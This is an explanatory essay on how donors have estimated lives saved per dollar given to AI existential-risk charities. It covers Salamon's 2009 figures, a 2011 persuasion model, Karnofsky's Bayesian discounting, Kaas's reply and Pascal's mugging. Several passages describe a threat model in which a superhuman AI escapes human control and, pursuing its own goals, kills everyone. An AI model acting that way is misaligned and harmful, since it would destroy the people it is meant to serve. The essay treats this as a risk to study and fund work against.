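# The expected value of donating to existential-risk organisations: survival under fast and slow AI takeoff, and what one more dollar does

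## The question and the parts of the calculation

Some charities work to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. A few focus on artificial intelligence because they think machines far more capable than people could escape human control and cause such a catastrophe. Since 2009, donors have tried to work out how much good a dollar given to one of these organisations does. Nobody can observe the answer, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no evidence of what prevented it. Donors therefore rely on estimates, most of which multiply a few probabilities by the number of lives at stake.

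Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give to either a health charity with measured results or a small organisation that works on AI risk. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists four health programmes that save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average, so $1,000 saves between 0.18 and 0.29 of a life.

Such a figure is calculated in several steps. In a worked example, GiveWell (2024) followed $3,000 through a Nigerian programme that gives young children preventive malaria medicine. The money pays for 2,189 monthly courses at about $1.37 each, enough to protect 498 children for a season. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year in that group and among the older children around them, 2.9 of them during the season. Academic studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of the deaths during the season, which means 1.3 lives saved. GiveWell then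 lowers the result to 1.0 because it expects other funders to respond to the gift by moving some of their own money elsewhere, an effect called crowding out. The final 1.0 is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it.

The AI-risk organisation has no such chain. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of how much giving $10 million to a particular group would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models himself, replied that nobody could produce such a number with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. He thought a very rough estimate was possible, but that whoever made it would have to invent some of the inputs, readers would dispute them, and changing them would radically change the result.

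### Risk, expectation and takeoff

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Extinction and a permanent worldwide tyranny would both qualify, but even a terrible conventional world war would not, because humanity could recover from it.

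Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Readers disputed how this applies to donations in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post about whether to fund the Singularity Institute, the small AI-risk charity at the centre of the early debate, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. One reader objected that a donor would need to be confident that the charity's work was effective. Another, Paul Crowley, answered that the donor need only believe that the expected change in risk, in the technical sense of "expected", is downward and not negligible. The philosopher Nick Beckstead added in the same thread that a one-in-ten-million chance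 of lowering existential risk by one percentage point is an expected reduction of one in a billion.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Older texts call these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. The distinction goes back at least to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who sorted possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

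Authors define fast and slow takeoff differently, so a quoted probability of "fast takeoff" means little without its threshold. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff might take under 100 hours and a soft one years. Bostrom later used three classes, which are set out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff lasting several years is therefore soft in Vinge's scheme and moderate in Bostrom's.

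Takeoff speed is also separate from AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2070 and vastly superhuman AI a week later has long timelines and a fast takeoff.

### The product

In its simplest form the calculation has four factors:

expected lives saved per dollar = *p* × *c* × *s* × *V*

The first factor, *p*, is the chance that somebody builds AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The second, *c*, is the chance that catastrophe follows if nobody does any further work to prevent it. A donor could estimate both without knowing that any charity existed. The third, *s*, is the share of that risk which one more dollar removes, and it is the only factor that describes the effect of money. *V* is the value of survival, expressed as a count of lives that depends on a judgement about whose lives to include.

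Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 50% and *c* is 10%, so the risk is 5%. If a gift of $1 million removes one five-hundredth of that risk, each dollar removes two billionths of it. If *V* is the 8 billion people now alive, each dollar saves 0.05 × 0.000000002 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8 lives in expectation.

Takeoff speed affects *c*. Suppose one takeoff in five would be fast, and 30% of fast takeoffs end in catastrophe, against 5% of slow ones. The conditional survival probability, which is the chance that humanity survives if a given scenario occurs, is then 70% for a fast takeoff and 95% for a slow one. Weighted by how often each occurs, fast takeoffs contribute six percentage points to *c* and slow ones four, which gives the same 10% as before. But *s* may depend on speed too. If a fast takeoff leaves no time to apply the organisation's research, the gift can reduce only the four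 points from slow takeoffs, and the expected lives per dollar fall from 0.8 to 0.32. A donor therefore needs more than a single probability of doom, because money may do least in the most dangerous scenario.

Published calculations divide the product into different factors. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), a student's attempt to value a research career, splits *s* into how far each doubling of research effort lowers the risk, how much of the field's output one researcher supplies, and the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. Hazem found no measurement of the first or the last. He also attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%, and later corrected the error. Because the factors are multiplied, that error alone changes the result by a factor of 33.

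The inputs can vary much more than that. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from April 2026, has a median case with 500 billion expected years of life at stake, a 50% chance that research succeeds, a 5% cut in risk if it does, and 2,500 researchers to divide the total among. Each researcher saves about five million years of life. The cautious case has 83 billion years, a 1% chance of success, a 1% cut in risk and 10,000 researchers, which gives 830 years each. The two results differ by a factor of about 6,000, even though none of the cautious inputs is absurd.

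A donor needs to know the effect of the marginal dollar, which is the next dollar on top of what an organisation or field already has. Dividing a field's whole effect by its number of researchers gives an average instead. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a similar calculation, explains why the marginal effect is smaller than the average. If 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting disaster, 500 researchers probably have well over half that chance, because the most useful work tends to get done first. The second 500 therefore add less per person than the average. A related term, room for more funding, means how much more money an organisation can use before its value per dollar falls sharply.

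### Lives per dollar and the price of a basis point

Some authors report lives saved per dollar, others dollars per life saved, and others the cost of a given cut in risk. From here on, the common unit is the price per basis point, which is the number of dollars needed to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk by one basis point saves 800,000 expected lives, so the cost per expected life is the price per basis point divided by 800,000. At $1 million per basis point, saving an expected life costs $1.25.

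| Price per basis point | Cost per expected life | Expected lives for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.25 | 800 |
| $100 million | $125 | 8 |
| $1 billion | $1,250 | 0.8 |
| $3.2 billion | $4,000 | 0.25 |
| $10 billion | $12,500 | 0.08 |

The donor's two candidates roughly tie in the $3.2 billion row, since $4,000 per life falls within GiveWell's range. At that price, $1,000 lowers existential risk by about one part in 32 billion. No study could detect a change that small, but the comparison with malaria medicine depends on whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than this.

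Beckstead believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion. He used this figure to test whether such bets were reasonable at all, not as a best guess. If we count only people now alive, that reduction saves eight lives in expectation. GiveWell's programmes save eight lives for $28,000 to $44,000, and many committed donors give more than that within a few years. A donor who accepts Beckstead's figure can therefore still expect to save more people alive today by funding malaria medicine.

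The conversion treats the catastrophe as the death of everyone alive and gives future generations no weight. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*, a post from the charity adviser SoGive, shows how much the result depends on whether future generations count. Its estimates of the number of beings at stake range from 8 billion to 5 × 10^55, so reducing the risk by one basis point would save between 800,000 and 5 × 10^51 lives in expectation.

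SoGive also separates risk this century from cumulative risk, the chance that humanity fails at any point in its future. A basis point of cumulative risk is much harder to remove. If humanity could last another 800,000 years and every century carried the same risk, removing one would require cutting the risk per century from one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a fall of 1,656 basis points. Unless an author states otherwise, a basis point of AI risk here means risk this century.

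The definition of a "life" also needs checking. *Introducing Impact List*, a July 2026 post, presents a website that ranks philanthropists by lives saved and defines a life as 80 years in full health. One commenter quotes the site's figure for AI risk as $137 per life over a 100-year horizon. Ignoring population growth and discounting, eight billion people over 100 years make 800 billion years, or 10 billion of the site's lives. A basis point is a million of those lives and costs roughly $137 million. In the common unit, that is about $171 per person now alive.

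### Donors and recipients, 2009 and 2026

In 2009 the main recipients were the Singularity Institute, whose staff had begun to estimate how many lives a dollar would save, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A few wealthy people and a small group of modest donors funded them. The sums were small. In the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* of December 2010, for example, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and software executive Edwin Evans matched other people's gifts up to that amount.

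By 2026 one grant could be almost 300 times as large. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded $36.6 million to the research group Redwood Research, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Its money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, though Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists life sciences, jobs and community programmes among the uses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, a fund with more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

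### Where people disagree

Some disagreement is about the method itself. In 2010, Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, accepted Crowley's argument if taken literally, but thought it fell far short of showing that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. Part of that dispute is about the prior, the probability distribution a donor holds before considering a particular estimate, and how much a rough calculation should change it.

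People who accept the method still disagree about the inputs. They give different odds of a fast takeoff, and of survival under a fast or a slow one. They also disagree about how much risk money removes, and some doubt that it removes any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part of work on AI is making its effect positive rather than negative. In the same discussion, Dickens thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. The value of a donation also depends on the organisation, which may lack room for more funding or have a large funder ready to fill any gap.

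Donors also disagree about when to give, since money kept back can go to a better opportunity later, if there is still time for it to help. In reply to Trazzi, Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, raised unsettled questions that affect the value of survival, about population ethics and about how many beings the far future will hold. A donor persuaded by all of this might still prefer to fund work on another existential risk. One commenter on *Introducing Impact List* cited peer-reviewed estimates that ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, very probably does more per dollar than work on AI.

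## The case for giving: early estimates of lives saved per dollar

The argument for giving to a small AI-risk charity begins with how little others were spending on the problem. Suppose a programme costs $60 million and has a 1% chance of preventing the extinction of 7 billion people. In expectation, it saves 70 million lives. A donor who gives $60 funds a millionth of the work and, if donors share credit in proportion to what they give, saves an expected 70 lives. If governments were already spending $60 billion, the same $60 would be a billionth of the total and would do far less.

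Even if the 1% estimate is far too high, the AI programme can still save more expected lives per dollar than malaria medicine. At $4,000 a life, which is within GiveWell's range, $60 million spent on malaria medicine saves 15,000 people. The AI programme would save as many in expectation if it had a one in 467,000 chance of preventing extinction. A donor who cares only about expected lives and puts the chance at one in 100,000 should therefore choose the AI programme. In a fundraising appeal, the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who gave money to the institute, as calling its work "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

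### Salamon's calculation

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, put numbers on this argument in October 2009, in the closing talk of the Singularity Summit in New York. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists the talk as "How much it matters to know what matters". One viewer recorded her four inputs in a forum post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, and then applied the same method to two kinds of AI development.

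| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity builds advanced AI before something else wipes it out | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, that AI kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Work already under way makes the difference | 30% | 7.7% |

Salamon gave the result as 7%, meaning the chance that AI would otherwise have killed everyone and that the work under way in 2009 prevents it. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) wrongly guessed that she meant a 7% chance of the world ending. In the product *p* × *c* × *s* × *V*, her *p* and *c* are both 80%, which makes that chance 64% if nobody builds safeguards. Current work as a whole removes 12% of this risk, because 40% of 30% is 12%.

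In another talk at the same conference, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon explained why she expected so much danger. She argued that a very powerful AI would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most goals would be better served by using the matter in human bodies for something else. She had some hope for safeguards because designers need only build one mind whose behaviour they can predict, rather than understand every possible mind, much as an engineer has to predict only the behaviour of the bridge under construction. Her argument supports a high estimate of the risk but doesn't establish whether it should be 80% or 50%. To support the 30% figure, she could point only to kinds of research that might help, such as moral psychology and theoretical computer science.

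Salamon then estimated the benefit of small contributions. She said half a day of work would save about 800 lives. A commenter on the Singularity Institute's appeal transcribed her estimate for donations as "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives", which is about eight lives per dollar.

Her other figures imply the total effort she divided by. Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million lives, which at eight lives per dollar gives about $61 million of effort. Measured in time, the total is about 610,000 half-days, or some 1,200 years of full-time work at 250 days a year. The two totals agree if a year of work costs $50,000, which is believable for a charity where, as an employee later recalled, most of the staff had once earned $36,000 a year.

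Eight lives per dollar is therefore an average over the whole $61 million, and it assumes that the rest of the money is raised. Within those limits, saving a life remains inexpensive even under much more pessimistic assumptions. If we halve all four probabilities and keep the cost the same, the estimate falls by a factor of 16, to half a life per dollar, or $2 per life.

### One chance in 2,000

The estimate of eight lives per dollar put some people off. One reader of the 2011 appeal wrote that a rough calculation with such a result is probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, called it "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give his money to the institute if the figure was true.

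A commenter on the same Singularity Institute appeal, who had not watched the talk, pointed out that eight lives per dollar means only a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction for each dollar. Ignoring the matching offer and any fall in the value of later dollars, the commenter calculated that doubling the institute's budget for a year would have roughly one chance in 2,000 of averting extinction, which implies a budget of about $500,000. Those odds didn't sound "obviously crazy" to the commenter, who added that an organisation would not have them merely because it claimed to work on extinction. Someone else replied that the figure matched their own estimates, and that no credible method could give an answer ten times lower.

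The evidence is too weak to support that reply. Small sums had rarely gone to preventing extinction, and nobody had a record of successes and failures that showed what doubling a budget achieves. Most people would find both one in 2,000 and one in 200,000 modest, yet the second figure makes each dollar a hundred times less effective. The restatement does remove one reason for rejecting Salamon's result out of hand. Eight lives per dollar seems absurd because so many lives are at stake, but the claim about what the charity can do is much smaller than it sounds.

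Salamon's "current work" also cannot have meant one year of the institute's own work, because her $61 million would have funded the institute at its implied budget for about 120 years. Her figure makes more sense as an estimate for everything that people would do about the problem over many years, of which the institute would do a small part.

### How much Salamon trusted her number

In 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic of the institute, published a line attributing to Salamon the claim that every dollar donated to MIRI, the institute's new name, would save eight lives. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, objected that Kruel had left out her warning. She had advised her audience to write such estimates down but not to trust them much, because they contained many simplifications and guesses, and to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. Another of her defenders said that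 she had estimated the value of making AI turn out well, and that MIRI worked on only one way of doing so.

Kruel's defenders correctly answered that Salamon had said the words and that her slide made the same point, so the remark was not a casual aside. Kruel had added the name of the recipient, but a listener could easily have inferred it because, according to The New Atlantis, Salamon ended by urging people to fund AI research and the institute.

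Salamon's next claim to the audience matters more than the missing warning. She said she had discussed the estimate with many people and the bargain seemed robust. A soft takeoff might make it ten times worse, she said, but a donation would still do an extraordinary amount of good for the money. Muehlhauser disagreed with her on this, even while defending her against Kruel, and Salamon then agreed with him. By then the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. She still thought a donation did a great deal of good, though less than she had estimated, and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

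### The minicamp model

Salamon's 30% covers every step between a donation and a safer AI. Two years later, a couple of participants in the Rationality Minicamp, a workshop on reasoning, tried to describe one way a donation could make AI safer. Their model, in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), starts with academic papers, which a donor can fund.

The model assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from the field, has the key insight that leads to advanced AI, and that humanity then survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. A donor should therefore try to persuade as many researchers as possible. Blog posts have already convinced the most receptive, and the least receptive would need years of friendship with someone who cares about safety. A hundred good papers in the right journals might convince the large group in between.

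Let *A* be the risk from AI, *R* the share of researchers whom the hundred papers would convince, and *C* the cost of one paper. Then:

reduction in risk per dollar = *A* × *R* / (100 × *C*)

The participants put *A* at 10% and *R* at 30%. For *C* they used $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year. A hundred papers then cost $10 million and lower the risk from 10% to 7%, a reduction of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar.

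The post multiplied this by 7 billion people and reported "a little over two" lives per dollar, but the correct answer is 21. The error understated the model's estimate of the benefit of giving by a factor of ten, yet the author still called the result enormous and became suspicious of it.

A commenter found a more serious problem. The post defines *A* as the probability that somebody creates AI, but the 10% is the probability that AI destroys humanity unless someone takes the right precautions. The post gives no argument for that number. The commenter asked why 0.000001% would be any less reasonable, and said that at that figure a donor would do better to build wells in Africa. The commenter was right about the donor, because with a risk ten million times smaller than 10%, saving a life by paying for papers would cost about $480,000.

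### Why persuasion might not be enough

Most of the critics accepted that AI was dangerous but disputed the assumption that a researcher who worries about the danger is a safe one. Yudkowsky replied that worrying is easy and does not give anyone the skill to build AI that reliably does what people want. Safe AI might need completely different methods from those behind the researcher's discovery. The best a persuaded researcher could do might be to abandon the project, and humanity would then be waiting for other researchers to have the same insight. He thought academic persuasion would gain a little time. He said that if convincing the right person were enough, he would have put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia.

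The delay he had in mind might have been short, because this kind of persuasion does little until it reaches nearly everyone. Suppose that 30% of researchers would abandon a dangerous discovery, the rest would go ahead, and each new discovery falls to a random researcher. On average, 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, discoveries would be abandoned before someone went ahead with one. If discoveries come two years apart, the hundred papers would delay that by about ten months. If 95% of researchers would abandon a dangerous discovery, the average would rise to 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the delay to 38 years.

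Carl Shulman, who also worked on AI risk, made the same point about delay and questioned the random draw. Companies and armies compete, and some of them will give up safety for speed, so reckless projects are more likely to finish first than their share of the field suggests. He also thought it a heroic assumption that every careful researcher succeeds. If safety were that easy, any group able to build AI would presumably take the precautions once it saw that it was close. The same assumptions, he wrote, would exaggerate the chances of the institute's own plan to assemble a small team and build safe AI.

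Salamon wrote that the model came from a couple of participants, and that neither the institute nor the minicamp had taught or endorsed it. She did not expect that convincing 30% of researchers would make humanity close to 30% safer. People who realise that a risk matters can still lack the judgement or knowledge to avoid it, and the decisions of people other than researchers also count.

One defender of the model conceded that it overestimated the effect, but not by orders of magnitude. The defender argued that a careful researcher would hand the project over to safety specialists, who would use whatever research existed by then. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but it makes a donation harder to justify, because the specialists and their research have to exist first and, as the defender acknowledged, they weren't limited by money. Another reader gave a better reason to pay for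 persuasion: some of the people persuaded would start working on the problem themselves. Universities employed far more clever people than the institute ever would, and already had ways to fund them.

Guy Srinivasan tried to quantify the objections. He cut the estimate by a factor of about ten to allow for rivals who would soon have the same insight and for the chance that safe AI would take much longer to build. He then supposed that perhaps 2% of the converts would be cautious in a way that had a 50% chance of preventing disaster, 10% in a way that had a 10% chance, and the remaining 88% in a way that had about a 1% chance. The average is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.01, or just under 3%, which cuts the estimate by a further factor of about 30. Together, the two corrections make the estimate about 300 times smaller. He thought persuasion might also spread through the field and reach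 80% of researchers, but this would raise the estimate by a factor of only about 1.5.

The estimated cost of the papers was also doubtful. One reader couldn't imagine what an eleventh paper would add after ten on the dangers of AI. The reply was that papers could study narrower questions, such as whether an AI's goals stay stable, and spread concern about safety indirectly. When asked about papers the institute had planned in 2010, Shulman admitted that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish them. Many appeared in some form after long delays, but one outside author never delivered. Even if each paper cost five times the model's figure, the result would fall by a factor of five, far less than Srinivasan's factor of 300.

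### What a basis point cost on these estimates

A basis point was worth 700,000 expected lives when 7 billion people were alive, so Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar implies a price of about $88,000 per basis point. In the minicamp model, $10 million buys 300 basis points, or about $33,000 each. The last column of the table uses today's population of 8 billion to make the figures comparable with GiveWell's.

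| Estimate | Price per basis point | Expected lives for $1,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | $88,000 | 9,100 |
| Salamon, with her allowance for a soft takeoff | $880,000 | 910 |
| Minicamp model, 2011 | $33,000 | 24,000 |
| Minicamp model, after Srinivasan's cuts | $10 million | 80 |
| Break-even with GiveWell's programmes | $3.2 billion | 0.25 |

The post's author wrote that only a further penalty of about a thousandfold would stop the minicamp's plan from being an extraordinarily good deal, and could not find one. By today's figures, that penalty would raise the price to $33 million per basis point and the cost of an expected life to about $42. The penalty would have to be about 96,000-fold to bring the plan level with malaria medicine. Srinivasan's corrections fall short of that by a factor of 320. His name appears among the donors who backed the Singularity Institute's matching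 offer that summer.

Another reader of the same thread drew a different lesson, that the simple model could be wrong by many orders of magnitude even though clever people had built it at an event devoted to careful reasoning and one of them had thought it good enough to publish. This reader thought such models were a good place to start, but wanted people to assume a very large margin of error, especially when deciding what to do. A wide margin does not by itself lower the expected value, because the true value could be above or below the estimate. It does so only if the donor already had some reason to think such bargains are rare, which is the objection from priors.

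## The case against relying on the estimates

Karnofsky, the best-known early critic of these estimates, wrote on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't see the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. Over the next two years he argued that rough estimates of enormous value are usually mistaken and that donors should give them little weight, which would mean that a gift would do much less good than Salamon thought. He argued separately that the institute's work might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case a gift would do harm.

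### Correcting an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky set out the statistical argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

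Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general method, for which Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. The donor starts with a prior in which the true value of a charity, *v*, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance *s*². Zero stands for an ordinary use of the money. The estimate, *m*, equals the true value plus a random error with mean 0 and variance *e*². Bayes's rule then makes the probability of each true value proportional to

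exp(−*v*² / 2*s*²) × exp(−(*m* − *v*)² / 2*e*²)

The left-hand factor is large for values that are common among charities, and the right-hand factor is large for values close to the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, which peaks where *v*/*s*² = (*m* − *v*)/*e*². Solving for *v* gives

adjusted value = *m* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If *s* is 1, an estimate of 10 is ten standard deviations better than an ordinary use of the money. If *e* is also 1, the adjusted value is 5. If *e* is 10, so that the true value could easily be zero, the adjusted value is 10 × 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.1. The donor then discards 99% of the estimate because the prior makes values near 10 extremely rare.

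As a precaution, some donors multiply a suspiciously large figure by 10% or 1%. Karnofsky thought this reduced the figure far too little. If the error is as large as the claim itself, so that *e* and *m* both equal *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls as the claim grows. The table compares this with the reasoning of a donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless.

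| Claimed value | Value allowing a 99.99% chance of error | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Anyone who compared only the raw estimates would let the child drown. He also worried that if donors rewarded the largest estimate even when the evidence for it was weak, charities would benefit from publishing large estimates and hiding their results.

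GiveWell's work had also made him sceptical. The more closely its staff examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found, and GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of figures on foreign aid. That experience supports discounting estimates in general, but it isn't enough to determine how large the discount should be for a kind of charity that GiveWell had never measured.

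Toby Ord, a philosopher at the donors' group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should correct estimates this way, and said his group already did so informally. But he disagreed that the true values of health programmes fit a bell curve, because some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

### How rare a great bargain is

In 2013 MIRI paid Steven Kaas to write a reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. It begins with an example in which Karnofsky is right. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. The expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that the value is 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if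 the true value is 100 as if it is not. The expected value still rises only to 0.54. The large payoff was so improbable at the start that fairly good evidence barely affects the decision.

Kaas objected that Karnofsky's bell curve makes large payoffs absurdly improbable. Under it, a value ten standard deviations out is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Carl Shulman had pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, fewer than one charity in tens of thousands should be four standard deviations above the median, and about one in hundreds of billions should be seven above, so someone who held this prior would have had trouble believing that vaccination was so cost-effective.

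For simplicity, Kaas supposed that a donation to reduce existential risk would save either the eight lives per dollar that Salamon estimated or none. If malaria medicine saves a life for $4,000, the existential-risk donation saves more lives in expectation unless the chance that Salamon is right is below one in 32,000. Kaas used $1,000 a life and put the threshold at about one in 10,000. He thought nobody had good grounds for being that confident that she was wrong.

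Much depends on the tail of the prior, meaning how quickly charities become rarer as they become more cost-effective. Kaas tried a power law, under which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible. In his model, every charity saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, and the share that saves at least *X* falls in proportion to *X*^−1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, the figure he took as the claim for foreign aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000, the figure he took as the claim for work on existential risk.

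Suppose the donor has equally strong evidence for both claims, 9,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability for the aid charity rises from 0.1% to about 90%, and the probability for the other charity rises from one in a million to about 0.9%. Each charity is then worth about 900 expected lives, so with this tail they tie on equal evidence. But the evidence for malaria medicine is much better than the evidence for anything the Singularity Institute did.

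If the share falls in proportion to 1/*X* instead, the same evidence gives the existential-risk charity a 47% chance of being as good as it claims, which works out to 47,000 expected lives against 990. This modest change in the shape of the prior turns a tie into a 48-fold advantage. Nobody has data on enough charities to choose between the two shapes, especially at the extreme end, so the adjustment can't decide the question alone.

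Several estimates that agree can overcome a sceptical prior, as Karnofsky himself had said. With *n* independent estimates, the error variance falls from *e*² to *e*²/*n*. In the example where one estimate of 10 shrank to 0.1, ten such estimates would give 0.9 and a hundred would give 5. Extra estimates help only if their errors are unrelated. Salamon and the minicamp participants knew one another and shared many assumptions, so the agreement between their calculations is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Kaas added that one very informative observation can count as much as several weak ones, and that repeatedly checking one step leaves the others as uncertain as before.

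He also warned donors against discounting twice. If an estimator has already lowered a figure because it looked too good, they have applied a prior, and a donor should correct only for the difference between that prior and their own. Salamon's estimate of a 30% chance that current work makes the difference was a personal judgement and presumably included some scepticism of this kind.

Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's title and always had. He thought the adjustment defeats the case for a charity only if the charity relies on the size of the stakes and lacks strong arguments that it is effective. He also thought a very low prior could be reasonable. If somebody picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, every candidate starts with a negligible probability, but we believe the answer as soon as we see it. He added that people who favoured existential-risk charities overlooked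 the long-term benefits of helping people now. By the end of the exchange, both men wanted a charity to make a strong case that it would have an effect. They differed mainly over how strong that case had to be and whether MIRI had made one.

### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment devised by Yudkowsky, a stranger asks you for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people. However small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Yudkowsky offered the case as an unsolved puzzle about expected value. Karnofsky's adjustment would let you keep the money, because the larger the threat, the less it would count.

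Critics often describe donations to AI-risk charities as Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had argued mainly that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was their main disagreement with him. Yudkowsky also rejected that argument, writing that people who work on existential risk shouldn't rely on tiny probabilities, partly because someone who accepts any probability, however small, no longer has to care whether the charity is any good.

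If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and each dollar lowers it by one in a billion, a $10 million programme lowers it to 9%. The effect of one dollar looks like the tiny probability in Pascal's mugging, but it comes from dividing a large project into dollars. The danger is as likely as many that people insure against, and the number of people now alive is known, so nobody can inflate it to make up for a weak argument. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, compared work on existential risk with voting and campaigning, which people consider reasonable although one person hardly ever changes the result. Kaas made the same comparison with political campaigns and medical research.

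One weakness of the comparison with elections is that nobody has measured what a $10 million research programme does to the risk from AI, whereas polls and past results show how often elections are close. If the programme has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing that fall from 10% to 9%, each dollar lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ on average, and saving a life costs $125,000 when we count only people now alive. To prefer the programme to malaria medicine, the donor would have to count a vast future population, which is much like the reasoning the mugger wants. A donor should therefore ask how likely the whole programme is to matter, because the chance per dollar is tiny for any large project.

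In a 2011 discussion of Salamon's estimate, one reader doubted that all possible work, even with unlimited funding, could reduce existential risk by more than about 1%. The reader wrote that the situation would feel different if society could achieve a cut of more than, say, 3%. The reader argued that people are bad at estimating small probabilities, so the 1% could itself be a gross overestimate, but that human judgement starts to work a little better at around 5%. Another reader replied that hardly anyone could be 97% confident that humanity has so little control over its future, and that the problem deserved serious thought even if the first reader was right.

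Even if the pessimist's figure of 1% is right, the work could still be a good bargain. If "1%" means one percentage point, all possible work would remove 100 basis points of risk. At the break-even price of $3.2 billion per basis point, that work could cost up to $320 billion and still do at least as much good per dollar as malaria medicine. If it means 1% of a 10% risk, the limit is $32 billion. Both limits are hundreds of times the cost Salamon assumed. The worry about overestimates is harder to answer, because the limit falls to $32 million if the true figure is 0.001% of a 10% risk.

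### Adding zeroes

The journalist Dylan Matthews took up the objection in Vox in 2015, after a conference on effective altruism at Google. When he asked about global poverty there, people commonly answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more, because 10⁵² people might live in the future (quoted in Ball 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours*). Matthews replied that this logic could defend almost anything, including paying a wizard who promised to save humanity.

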